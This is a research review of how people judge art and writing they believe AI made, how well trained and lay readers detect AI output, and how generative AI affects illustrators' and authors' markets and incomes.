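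One group of students saw each painting for half a second while holding a four-digit number in mind, and rated it at once. A second group looked at each painting for at least five seconds and was told to consider its intended meaning. The AI label lowered the first group's ratings by 0.11 points on a seven-point scale and the second group's by 0.45. In another experiment, some participants read a description of about 30 words with each painting, which pointed out its features and what they might evoke but didn't mention an artist. The AI label lowered these participants' ratings less, mainly through a change in how interesting they found the paintings rather than how pleasant the paintings were at first sight.

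The last result favours the idea that people struggle to find meaning in AI pictures, because a caption about snow and lamplight is unlikely to weaken objections to how companies train AI. The comparison between the two groups of students is less decisive, because asking people to consider the "intended creative meaning" practically invites them to think about the artist. Everyone also saw both labels, and those with more time had more chance to guess what the researchers were testing.

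People also tend to assume that work they love was made by a person. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test from late 2024 in which a blogger asked readers which of 50 pictures AI had made. The 26 AI pictures were chosen to have no obvious defects, and the median participant got 60% right. Participants judged the picture they named as their favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% when everyone else judged the same pictures.

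People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after adjusting for how human the picture looked in general and how readily each person answered "human". The difference was nearly the same for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) and human-made ones (22.4 points), so recognising famous paintings cannot explain it.

Participants named their favourite only after judging who made each picture, so they may have picked it from those they already thought were human. The researchers therefore reanalysed data from a poetry experiment in which 230 people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. Each extra point on the seven-point rating scale went with a rise of 11.5 percentage points in the chance that they guessed a human. Poems that people believed were human also scored 0.89 points higher than those they believed were AI. The gap was similar,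 at 0.81 points, among other participants who were told the supposed author. People seem either to treat their enjoyment as evidence of a human author or to enjoy a poem more because they already suspect one, but the data cannot show which.

### Threatened human uniqueness

A third account is that the penalty is a defence against symbolic threat. If creativity is part of what makes people special, admiring a machine's painting means accepting that people are less special. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence for this from four experiments with 1,708 participants. People found the same work less creative and felt less awe when they thought AI had made it, particularly if they believed that creativity is uniquely human. PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* (2023) reports that in the third experiment, the difference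 in awe appeared only among people who held this belief strongly.

In six experiments by another team, also from 2023 and with 2,965 participants in total, people found a painting labelled as human-made more creative if they had just seen one labelled as AI-made than if they had just seen another labelled as human-made. They may have been defending human artists, but it could equally be simple contrast, as when lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand.

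Later evidence is less favorable to the threat account. In two of their experiments, each with about 900 participants, Raj and colleagues measured both identity threat and authenticity, and only authenticity explained the penalty in either experiment. Gabbiadini and colleagues' basketball clip did make people feel more symbolic threat when they thought AI had made it, but that feeling may not be what lowers the ratings. Millet and colleagues' participants also already held their beliefs about creativity, and people who think creativity is uniquely human may differ from others in many ways, including how much they value an artist's effort or intentions.

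On average, people judge work more harshly when they learn that AI was involved. The apparent lack of effort and of a mind behind the work explains this better than a perceived threat to human uniqueness. Effort and mind are hard to separate, because people who hear that a machine made something in seconds usually also conclude that nobody cared about it. How much either matters also depends on what people want from the maker. A person can want sincerity from a friend, judgement from a journalist and nothing in particular from whoever wrote the song playing in a shop.

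### What audiences want a human for

In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked 5,023 US adults to imagine seven situations in which they learned afterwards that AI had been involved, and published the results in *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*.

| Where AI turned out to be involved | React negatively | View unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| A political candidate's speech they liked | 71% | 25% |
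| The decision on their loan application | 57% | 35% |
| A news article that informed them | 56% | 36% |
| A painting they liked | 49% | 48% |
| A doctor's promising treatment plan | 45% | 41% |
| A customer service conversation | 41% | 53% |
| A song they liked | 38% | 58% |

The speech and the song are at opposite ends of the table, although people said they liked both before learning that AI was involved. Voters listen to a speech partly to find out what the candidate believes and how they think, and AI help makes it a worse guide to both. But a listener can enjoy a song without wanting to learn about the songwriter. The treatment plan drew the largest share of positive reactions (13%), perhaps because patients care more about getting better than about who had the idea.

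Pew's wording may have widened the gap between the speech and the song. For the speech, Pew asked whether people would like the candidate less, but for the song and the painting it asked about the work. McGuire's experiments suggest that people tend to judge the creator more harshly than the work, so they might have responded more harshly if Pew had asked about the songwriter.

A study in Japan supports the idea that people mind AI most in personal messages. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, had 261 people read six kinds of text, from encyclopedia entries to letters thanking or encouraging a friend. Readers rated the author, were told that AI had written or edited some share of the text, and rated the author again. The stated share varied, although AI had written all of the text. The larger the stated share,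 the more their ratings fell.

Letters and emails to friends did worst on trust, caring and likability. The author's likability fell about half a point more on a seven-point scale than it did for factual descriptions. But ratings of the author's competence fell less for personal messages than for factual ones. Expertise matters more to someone reading an encyclopedia entry than to a friend in hospital, who mostly wants to feel that someone cares. One participant who learned that AI had contributed a tenth of an apology letter said, "I can't help but question whether it's truly sincere."

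In their comments, readers mentioned several of the causes discussed above. Of 929 comments, 103 were complaints about too little human effort and 71 about lost warmth or sincerity. In 144, readers questioned the author's credibility or expertise, mostly for factual and analytical texts, and in 183 they considered the use of AI appropriate. In another 132, they called the style awkward or mechanical. The researchers had chosen at random which sentences to highlight as AI-written, so these readers found machine-like prose wherever they expected it, much like the judges who changed their criteria in Haverals and Martin's test.

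Labeling a text as AI-generated sometimes makes little difference when people read for information or argument. In an experiment described in Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*, more than 1,500 people read AI-generated messages about policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages were about equally persuasive whether readers thought they came from an AI, a human expert or an unnamed author. According to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages*, 92% believed the labels, so the result wasn't due to people ignoring them. Authorship may matter less for an argument than for an apology because readers can judge an argument on its merits.

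Other experiments with information have found some effect. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), an AI label made people think information was less accurate, but had limited effects beyond that. The Debrief reports on a study in which 433 people rated social media posts about health and food safety. Labeling posts as AI-generated made true ones less credible, but often made false ones more credible. A community that labels AI content to protect its members from misinformation could therefore make some of that misinformation more believable.

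### Imagined and measured reactions

Pew's respondents were predicting their reactions to paintings and songs they had not seen or heard. Their answers are good evidence of what people think they should mind, but weaker evidence of how they will judge a real work.

Survey answers and measured reactions show opposite age patterns. In Pew's survey, 66% of adults under 30 said they would like a painting less on learning that AI had made it, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. For songs, the figures were 53% and 26%. But de Rooij's meta-analysis of measured reactions found a weaker bias among younger people, and older readers reacted more negatively to the AI label in the policy experiment.

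Timing may explain part of the disagreement, since de Rooij's studies appeared between 2017 and September 2024, and young people may have turned against AI art since then. Young people may also feel more strongly that they ought to reject AI art, whatever they feel when they look at it. No study has put the question in both forms to the same people at the same time, so neither source shows that one generation minds AI art more than another.

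Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, compared what people said with what they were willing to give up. In December 2024, they showed 654 Americans a story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. GPT-4 had written it in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half the participants believed Brown was the author, and half knew it was ChatGPT. The researchers stopped the story partway through and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus people would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. They drew a price at random and held people to their answers, so nobody gained by exaggerating.

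The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. It made almost no difference to how much people would pay for the ending (0.2 cents) or how long they would work for it (0.04 minutes), and people spent about as long reading. 36.6% of participants said they would pay more for human writing, most often because they found it more meaningful or cared about writers' livelihoods. These people rated the AI-labelled story half a standard deviation lower, but offered about as much for its ending as for the ending of a story by Brown.

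Raj and colleagues found a similar result when they offered people another text to read in exchange for a ten-cent bonus. The AI label had no reliable effect on how many accepted, although its effect on appeal was also unclear in that experiment. Ten or fifty cents is too little to test people's principles well, and curiosity about an ending may outweigh any feeling about its author. People also chose in private, where refusing an AI story would not win them anyone's approval.

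Evidence from advertisements and TikTok videos suggests that behaviour does change when people learn that AI was involved before they become interested. Abel and Johnson's readers had already started reading and were deciding whether to finish, whereas people who see an advertisement are still deciding whether to click. A label may therefore deter people most on a busy feed, where they choose what to look at in a second or two.

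Stated dislike is an even poorer guide to what people will like when there is no label. In the picture test, 47% of the participants with the lowest opinion of AI art chose an AI-made picture as their favourite, compared with 60% of those with the highest opinion. Of the people in the first group who did so, 80% believed a person had made it. Yet that group was the most accurate at spotting AI pictures overall. The participants were readers of one blog and probably more interested in AI than most people, but the result shows that someone can sincerely detest AI art and still like a particular example. It also gives creators a reason to keep quiet about using AI.

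Reactions also depend on the other content people see alongside a work. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes research in which people distrusted AI-written text mainly where some of the content seemed human and some did not. In the six experiments from 2023, the penalty was broader when the same person rated works with both labels. When separate groups each saw only one label, it was mostly limited to judgements of skill and price. Members of a forum where every picture comes from an AI model therefore have less reason for suspicion than members of the wildlife-photography group, where real and generated owls can appear side by side.

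## What trained readers notice that others do not

Even when nobody has told them that AI made the owl picture, an illustrator might notice feathers that lie the wrong way, while a casual visitor just sees a charming owl. An AI label lowers ratings by itself, so a test of whether training changes what people see should leave the labels off.

### Unlabelled excerpts

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared literary prose by human writers and AI models. The researchers asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 celebrated authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Nearly all the writers had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual top degree in the field. Three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions as the writers: 20 sample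 passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of the excerpt's intended content.

Readers then saw a human excerpt beside an AI excerpt with the same content and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the closer imitation. The trained readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college graduates in Britain and the United States with no special training in writing. Three trained readers and 19 general readers judged each pair.

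The trained readers strongly preferred the human excerpts, with odds ratios of 0.13 for writing quality and 0.16 for style (values below 1 favour the human writer). The general readers preferred the AI excerpts for quality (1.82) and had no reliable preference on style (1.06).

Trained readers chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time, and general readers chose it about 57% of the time. These percentages come from the odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82, which the researchers calculated by dividing the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. In a forced choice between two excerpts, the second odds are the inverse of the first, so the ratio is the square of the odds of choosing AI. The square root of 0.13 is about 0.36, which gives 27% (0.36 / 1.36), and the square root of 1.82 is about 1.35, which gives 57% (1.35 / 2.35). Treating 0.13 as the odds of choosing AI would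 wrongly give about 12% (0.13 / 1.13) for the trained readers.

General readers chose the AI excerpt in 62% of quality comparisons involving GPT-4o, 60% involving Claude and 50% involving Gemini, an average of 57%. Trained readers chose it in 19%, 43% and 19%, an average of 27%. The researchers describe the trained readers' preference for human writing as six- to eight-fold, but those figures are odds ratios. On quality, trained readers picked the human excerpt only about 2.7 times as often as the AI one, and their preference for human excerpts over Claude's was too small to be statistically reliable.

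*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a higher figure for the same 28 readers, who preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of pairs. That figure is based on the majority verdict for each pair, so a two-to-one vote counts the same as a unanimous one.

The trained readers also agreed with each other far more than the general readers did. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, was 0.41 for quality and 0.58 for style, compared with 0.08 and 0.10 for the general readers. As a group, the general readers leaned towards AI, but they agreed little on which excerpts were good.

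### What each group looked for

Chakrabarty and Dhillon had readers explain their choices and compared the trained readers' explanations with those of 131 lay readers. The lay readers mostly praised writing that flowed well, seemed organised or was easy to follow. When a passage moved them, they tended to say so without saying how. The trained readers wrote more (126 words on average, against 79) and discussed imagery, sentence rhythm and the narrator's point of view. They objected to clichés and to narrators who explained what a scene had already made clear.

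One lay reader, judging an imitation of David Foster Wallace, asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long". Wallace is known for very long sentences, so a trained reader would look for them, but this reader counted them as a fault.

### Fine-tuning on an author's books

In the second part of the experiment, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, continuing its training on a narrower set of texts. They bought the books of 30 living authors and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o summarised each passage, and the researchers trained a separate version of the model for each author to turn the summaries back into the author's prose. Many writers object to this use of books. The researchers excluded from the training the passages that readers would later see as originals.

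Both groups of readers now preferred the AI excerpts.

| What readers judged | Trained: odds ratio | Trained: chose AI | General: odds ratio | General: chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Prompted AI, style | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Fine-tuned AI, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Fine-tuned AI, style | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

Whether trained readers preferred a human excerpt could depend on which model it was compared with. One writer imitated Tony Tulathimutte in a passage about a man who comes out by email and is disappointed by how calmly everyone takes it. All three trained readers preferred it to the version by prompted GPT-4o, and two complained about the AI's spaghetti simile. But all three preferred the fine-tuned model's version to the human one, and one praised its internet slang for "an authenticity that's lacking"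 in the human passage.

The trained readers' agreement about quality rose to 0.67, although their choices were split 58 to 42. They must have largely agreed on which excerpt in each pair was better, rather than simply becoming confused, but they now often preferred the AI's.

Fine-tuning seems to have removed many of the features that made the text recognizable as AI-generated. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés were part of the difference, though by the researchers' estimate they explained only 16% of the link between a high Pangram score and rejection by trained readers.

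Experts therefore can't always recognize AI writing, even from 2024 models. The trained readers disliked prompted AI writing because of particular faults, which a developer can train away. Some of the writers had believed otherwise. In interviews with Chakrabarty and Dhillon, one who often edits school essays and felt good at spotting AI called the fine-tuned excerpts "surprising and frightening". Another, who was more upset that she had chosen the AI than that others had, said, "you want to always be picking the person".

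But general readers favoured the fine-tuned excerpts by a wider margin than trained readers did, on both quality and style. Chakrabarty and Dhillon had found no reliable gap between the two groups after fine-tuning, probably because they had fewer lay readers and counted only majority verdicts.

### How far the result reaches

Only 28 trained readers took part, but the uncertainty is too small to overturn their preference for the quality of human writing over prompted AI. Converted into shares, the 95% confidence interval for how often they chose prompted AI on quality is about 20% to 35%, well below half. Their preference for the quality of fine-tuned AI is less certain, with an interval of 52% to 64%. It also rests on only 30 AI excerpts, one for each author, and the researchers compared each with three human excerpts.

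The fine-tuned models had some advantages. They had trained on all of an author's available books, while the human writers worked from 20 passages and whatever they remembered from their own reading. The researchers also had GPT-4o correct grammar and awkward phrasing in the fine-tuned excerpts before anyone judged them. And the writers were paid to imitate other authors, so the experiment does not compare AI with their best work in their own voices.

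Readers cannot judge from a 450-word excerpt whether a plot holds together or a character changes convincingly. Trained readers might well prefer human work again if they read whole novels. This limit matters less for online communities, where most posts, captions and product descriptions are shorter than the excerpts.

Trained readers' taste may also reflect conventions taught in writing programmes rather than better judgement. The 28 readers came from a handful of programmes and had written the human excerpts themselves, so they were judging work by people with similar training. One of them told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that "the homogenizing voice of AI" was no different from what MFA programmes do to their students. Loyalty to that training cannot fully explain the readers' preferences, because they came to prefer the AI's writing to their peers' once the AI improved. But the fine-tuned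 models had learned from books by authors such as George Saunders and Junot Díaz, who also hold MFAs, and readers trained to admire such books would probably admire good imitations of them.

The evidence that training sharpens perception is better in visual art. Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise Elevates AI Usage*, describe earlier research in which art students outperformed other students even on visual tasks that required no drawing. In their own experiment, 50 professional artists and 49 laypeople with similar education used the same image generator. The artists were better both at copying a given picture closely and at producing pictures that differed from it.

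We can measure how close a copy is to the original, but there is no agreed measure of which text is better written. Most plausibly, training helps people notice things that are really there, such as a cliché or a badly drawn wing, and also teaches them how much to mind. The reader who disliked the long sentences had noticed them but had not learned how much to mind them.

### Who can tell that AI made it

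The readers in these experiments chose the excerpt they preferred and did not have to guess who had written it. Most people do badly when asked to guess. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites six experiments with 4,600 participants in which people identified AI-written self-descriptions 50% to 52% of the time, which is close to chance. In another study it cites, training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

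Expertise in language helps less than one might expect. According to *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), a review of earlier research, three annotators who had majored in linguistics did only slightly better than chance. Teachers of English as a second language recognised AI-generated essays with 61% accuracy, and 67% after a little practice.

People who regularly write with chatbots can be much better than other readers at recognizing AI-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to judge whether a person or an AI had written each nonfiction article. Among the first 60 articles, the five freelancers who often used AI for writing or editing caught 92.7% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones. Over all 300 articles, including some the researchers had altered to avoid detection,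 their majority vote was wrong only once.

Four other readers never used chatbots, or used them only for things other than writing. They flagged 57% of the AI articles but also about 52% of the human ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. Yet they rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5, not far below the frequent users' 4.39. They tended to treat any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and thought people were more likely than AI to write grammatically. The frequent users knew that chatbots overuse words such as "testament" and "crucial", and that people make more grammatical mistakes than AI does.

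Nine people are too few to show how common this skill is. Russell and colleagues also found one excellent detector and then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, so the group shows what is possible rather than what is typical. The five worked with text as well as with chatbots, so it is hard to tell how much each kind of experience contributed to their skill. The skill also did not always carry over to new models. One of the five caught at least 87% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude, but only 17% of those by a newer model, o1-pro, and none after the researchers had made its articles sound more human.

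*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) reports that people who used language models more often were no better at recognising AI text. The two results can both be right, because people who use chatbots equally often may use them for different things. A person who asks for recipes every day doesn't study the chatbot's prose the way an editor does. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) describes research in which merely being exposed to a mixture of human and AI content online did not improve detection, and may have made AI text seem more human.

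Craft knowledge seems to help more with pictures. In *Organic or Diffused* (2024), professional artists correctly judged whether pictures were human art or AI-generated about 75% of the time. They looked for inconsistencies in fine detail and did better than general users. Chen and colleagues found a smaller advantage in the online picture test described earlier. People who considered themselves art experts were right 66.9% of the time, compared with 59.0% for people with no familiarity with art.

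People with that expertise still tended to assume that a person had made their favourite picture. The tendency was weaker among the 63 participants who described AI art as their job or greatest passion (7 percentage points, about 15 points lower than among everyone else). Knowing what AI can do may reduce this tendency more than knowing about art does, although 63 people is a small group.

Photographs are even harder to identify. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people sorted difficult real and AI-generated photographs with an average accuracy of 54%, and they improved little when they tried again. Targeted teaching may work better than repetition, since *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports gains among 32 analysts. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) points out that image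 generators and viewers both keep changing, so any accuracy figure applies to particular models at a particular time.

### Noticing without minding

People can also sense a difference and like it. *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* (van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues, 2025) paired 50 lesser-known paintings by famous artists with AI-generated pictures in similar styles. One group of students, who were told nothing about AI, preferred the AI pictures. Another group, asked to pick out the AI picture in each pair, did slightly better than chance. The AI pictures that the first group liked most tended to be the ones that the second group identified most easily (a correlation of 0.42), so the features that made these pictures recognizable as AI-generated may also have made them attractive.

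The students' experience of art did not predict their preferences, nor did it reliably predict their accuracy. But none of them were professionals, and they rated their knowledge of art history at only about 30 out of 100. The result is weak evidence about illustrators, who might identify the same polished look and find it tiresome.

People who can't recognise AI may still act on their suspicions. Grassini and Koivisto (2024), in *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, showed 201 people unlabelled pictures. On average, they liked the AI-generated pictures more than the human-made ones (59 out of 100, compared with 47) and thought them very slightly more likely to be human-made. The more strongly they believed that a picture was AI-generated, the less they liked it, whether or not AI had made it. In a community where few members have a trained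 eye, much of the hostility meant for AI could be directed at people who made their pictures by hand.

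## Competition for paid work

An illustrator can lose a commission to a generated owl even if the owl's feathers lie the wrong way, because the client only has to find it good enough. Suppose a publisher would have paid the illustrator $100 for an owl but uses an image generator instead. The illustrator loses $100, even though the picture cost the publisher almost nothing. When someone on the joke forum generates the same owl, no illustrator loses anything, because that person would never have paid for one. Displacement therefore depends on how many AI pictures replace ones that someone would have bought, which may be a small share of all the pictures people generate.

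Illustrators can also lose money on the commissions they keep. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025. One said that clients offer her less for a design and explain, "I can do this with AI, too." These clients can lower the price without generating anything. Another freelancer said his circle had an unwritten rule that nobody would design a logo for less than five dollars, but designers now charge one to three dollars. He blamed inexperienced freelancers first, and then AI and websites that offer ready-made templates, so AI was probably only part of the cause.

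Illustrators also put pressure on each other. One who drafts with AI can finish sooner and charge less, which gives the others a reason to use it too. Once most of them do, the time they save may lead to lower prices rather than higher pay. Hasan calls this the "adoption bind" and presents it as an idea to test. Only three of the 30 freelancers described price pressure directly, and none said their own use of AI had lowered their prices. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) cites separate research in which AI's efficiency led clients to pay less, with freelancers and early-career artists affected most.

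Lower prices also bring in new buyers. If a picture of an owl costs $50 instead of $100 and twice as many people order one, illustrators as a group earn the same amount for twice as many pictures. They are better off only if AI tools save them enough time and few new sellers arrive to share the orders, while buyers gain in either case.

Some buyers won't accept AI art as a substitute at any price. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) describes online communities where people commission art partly for the skill and effort that go into it. One illustrator in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* said the spread of AI art "just brought me more customers". Such buyers need to know that a person made the picture, which is why Makridis (2026), in *Creative Work In The Age Of Generative AI*, argues that credible proof of a work's origin could become economically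 important.

### Fewer jobs on freelance platforms

Early displacement is easier to detect on freelance platforms because most jobs are short and the platform records them. But demand for illustration can also fall for other reasons, such as a weak economy. Most studies therefore use a difference-in-differences design. This design subtracts the change in jobs that an AI tool barely affected from the change in the affected jobs over the same period after the tool appeared. If illustration jobs fell by 20% and video-editing jobs by 5%, the estimated effect would be a fall of 15 percentage points. The method works only if both kinds of job would have followed the same trend without AI.

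In *Who is AI replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu compared writing and coding jobs that AI could easily automate with jobs that needed more manual skills. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for the first group had fallen 21% relative to the second. According to Hasan, the same study found a 17% fall in posts for image creation after image generators arrived. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* reports that the data covered 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023, and that posts for writing jobs fell the most.

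A study of Upwork, another large freelancing platform, found smaller losses. In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou report that after ChatGPT's release, freelancers in text-heavy occupations such as proofreading won about 2% fewer new contracts per month and earned about 5% less. Freelancers in image work had losses of the same size after the release of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. The data covered only the first six to eight months after each release, and the losses were still growing when the data ended.

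These results are compatible because the first study counted the jobs clients advertised, and the second tracked the jobs freelancers won and what they earned. A designer who finds fewer logo jobs can bid for other work, and when some designers leave the platform, those who stay have fewer competitors. A 17% fall in job posts therefore doesn't mean the average illustrator lost 17% of their income.

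Some early studies found no clear loss in image work. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found no clear effect on image-related freelance jobs and suggested that the image generators of the time were not versatile or powerful enough. Makridis's *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* found little evidence that American artists' earnings had fallen by 2023, and mixed evidence on employment. But it ranked artistic occupations by their exposure to language models, so it could easily have missed losses caused by image generators. All these studies measured the effects of early tools, and image generators have improved a great deal since.

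### Cheaper pictures and more orders

In October 2022, hackers leaked the image generator of NovelAI, a company that sold AI-made pictures in the style of Japanese animation, which let anyone make such pictures for free. The leak soon spread through Chinese social media, where few people had had access to image generators before. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong used the leak as a natural experiment (an event outside the researchers' control that affects one group and not another) in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023). Using 197,068 records from a leading Chinese platform for commissioned art, they compared orders for anime characters with orders for wallpaper, which the leaked model could not make.

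Zhang and colleagues report that the average price of anime pictures fell by 64%, while orders rose by 121% and total revenue by 56%. These percentages cannot all be right, because a 64% fall in price and a 121% rise in orders would reduce revenue by about 20% (0.36 × 2.21 ≈ 0.80). The figures are consistent if they are changes in logarithms that the researchers read as percentages, because −0.64 + 1.21 is 0.57, almost exactly the reported 0.56. In that case, prices fell by about 47%, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75%.

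Under either interpretation, prices fell sharply and many more people ordered pictures. Most of the growth came from people who wanted cheap pictures for themselves, while commercial orders hardly changed. Artists who had registered before the leak won 97% of the orders after it, so newcomers with a free image generator did not take over the market.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that everyone benefited, but the order records include what the artists were paid, not how long they worked. An artist who draws three pictures for less than twice the old income is better off only if each picture takes much less time. The data also end in February 2023, less than five months after the leak, so newcomers had little time to build a reputation.

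### More sellers and more books

Some stock-image sites charge the same for every picture, so prices there cannot fall. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studied one of the largest such sites, which began accepting labelled AI images in December 2022. For legal reasons, the site still banned AI images featuring real brands. Goldberg and Lam used data on about 3.3 million images to compare searches such as "tennis ball" with searches for brand names.

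After the change, the number of active sellers rose by 88% and the number of new images by 78%, but the number of artists who sold images made without AI fell by 23%. Total sales rose by 39%, while sales of images made without AI fell substantially, so buyers were choosing some AI images in their place. Since new images increased twice as fast as sales, the average new image was about 22% less likely to find a buyer (1.39 / 1.78 = 0.78). A seller who can produce hundreds of images with AI may accept those odds more easily than a photographer who has to travel to take each one.

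Books can compete in the same way even though nobody commissions them. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran an AI-text detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon, none of which disclosed whether they contained AI-generated text. In a fifth of the books, the detector attributed more than 25% of the text to AI. These books earned 11.3% of the revenue, but their share of sales rose from almost zero in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026.

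In the whole sample, 19.2 times as many novels were selling in the first quarter of 2026 as in the first quarter of 2023, but together they earned only 8.9 times as much. The sample includes only books published since January 2023, so the number on sale was bound to grow quickly from a very low start. If novels sell best when they are new, average revenue per book would also fall as the sample aged, even if nobody used AI. The comparison therefore doesn't show that AI books have reduced what each author earns.

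A better comparison in the same study uses each book's sales up to 90 days after publication. Among books with no detected AI text, revenue per selling book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of the eight genres. The exception was the combined genre of fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where AI text arrived latest and was least common, and where revenue per book rose by 35%. This pattern would be expected if AI books were taking sales from others, but eight genres are too few to rule out other causes, such as changes in readers' tastes or more people self-publishing.

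### Who loses first and who gains

Researchers disagree about whether beginners or established freelancers lose more. Hasan's interviewees mostly expected beginners and people doing basic tasks to suffer, and one web developer said AI had already replaced all the junior positions. But on Upwork, freelancers with the best records lost more contracts and earnings than others in the same occupation. Hui, Reshef and Zhou suggest that AI lets less experienced freelancers produce work nearly as good, so clients have less reason to pay extra for a strong reputation.

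AI can hurt experienced freelancers and beginners at the same time. A top-rated copywriter can lose the most money because they were earning more, while a beginner can no longer find low-paid first jobs. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes a study in which demand for writing and translation fell most for short jobs. In fields where AI makes people more useful, such as machine learning, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices. If small jobs disappear, beginners also lose the practice they need to become skilled.

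On the stock-image site, the effect of AI also varied by subject. Small markets for unusual subjects changed the most, and production in some of them shifted almost completely to AI. Artists who made pictures of people kept more of their market. A picture of a recognisable person needs that person's legal permission, which is harder to arrange when AI generates the likeness. Pictures of animals need no such permission, so wildlife illustrators don't have this protection.

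Buyers benefit most clearly, because they pay less or have more to choose from. Some sellers who use AI have also done well. In the study of novels, the most successful author name brought in $1.7 million, before Amazon's share, from eight books with substantial AI text. Artists who use the tools can also gain, as those on the Chinese platform may have, but only while the price of their work falls more slowly than the time it takes.

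### Fear of job loss and actual job loss

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, compared what American workers in all occupations fear with what has happened so far. They surveyed about 25,100 workers between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers estimated a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. The average was 25% among those who used it at work and 18% among those who didn't.

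Workers who didn't use AI on the job put the risk at 18% on average, but 53% of them put it below 5%, so a worried minority must have pulled the average up. Among workers who did use AI in their jobs, 48.5% of the less fearful used it for writing, compared with 33.9% of the more fearful. The more fearful were more likely to use it for programming and designing technology, which Hartley and colleagues think are more often the core of someone's job.

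To measure actual losses, Hartley and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, comparing job postings and layoffs in occupations more and less exposed to AI before and after ChatGPT's release. They found no statistically reliable change in either. For every 10 percentage points of additional expected AI use in an occupation, postings fell by an estimated 2.7% relative to other occupations, but the data were also consistent with no change or with a fall of about 8%. Using another measure of exposure, based largely on actual AI use, they found a statistically reliable 11% fall in postings. They trust this result less, because companies that already want to cut labour costs may be quicker to adopt AI.

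The study does not show that the workers' fears are wrong. The researchers asked the whole sample about job loss only in March 2026, so those answers concern the period up to early 2028. The job-posting data end in February 2025 and the layoff data in November 2025. Hartley and colleagues say they cannot tell whether workers are correctly predicting losses or misjudging what AI will do to their jobs.

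The analysis would also miss much of what worries illustrators. It groups workers into about 85 broad occupations, so gains elsewhere in the same group could hide losses among illustrators. It would also overlook an illustrator who loses half their clients, because that is not a layoff.

Even among artists, fear seems to be more common than lost income. The survey of 378 professional visual artists found that 80% felt they were competing with generative AI and 90% said it had reduced their opportunities to earn. Fewer (54%) said it had reduced their income, while 43% reported no clear effect. The researchers recruited mainly through artists' online networks and told people the survey was about AI's effects on their work, which probably attracted those with the most complaints. But artists who had already left the profession may have been less likely to see it.

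### AI in one's own trade and in others

If personal stake drives people's opinions, they should mind AI more in their own trade than in other people's. Game artists are far more hostile to AI than executives, but the two groups differ in many ways besides their stake. A better test would be to ask the same people about AI that competes with them and AI that doesn't. Consistent with this prediction, the 14 visual artists in *ORIBA* rated text systems higher than image generators (4.07 against 3.07 out of 5).

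The gap is in the expected direction, but a sample of 14 people is too small to show how large it is. If each artist's two answers were unrelated, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.9 points. The average of 3.07 is also close to neutral, perhaps because artists who volunteer to test a chatbot view AI more favorably than most artists do. The gap may also have little to do with income. Most of these artists' characters are personal projects rather than commissions, and some artists objected that developers had trained image generators on artwork without permission.

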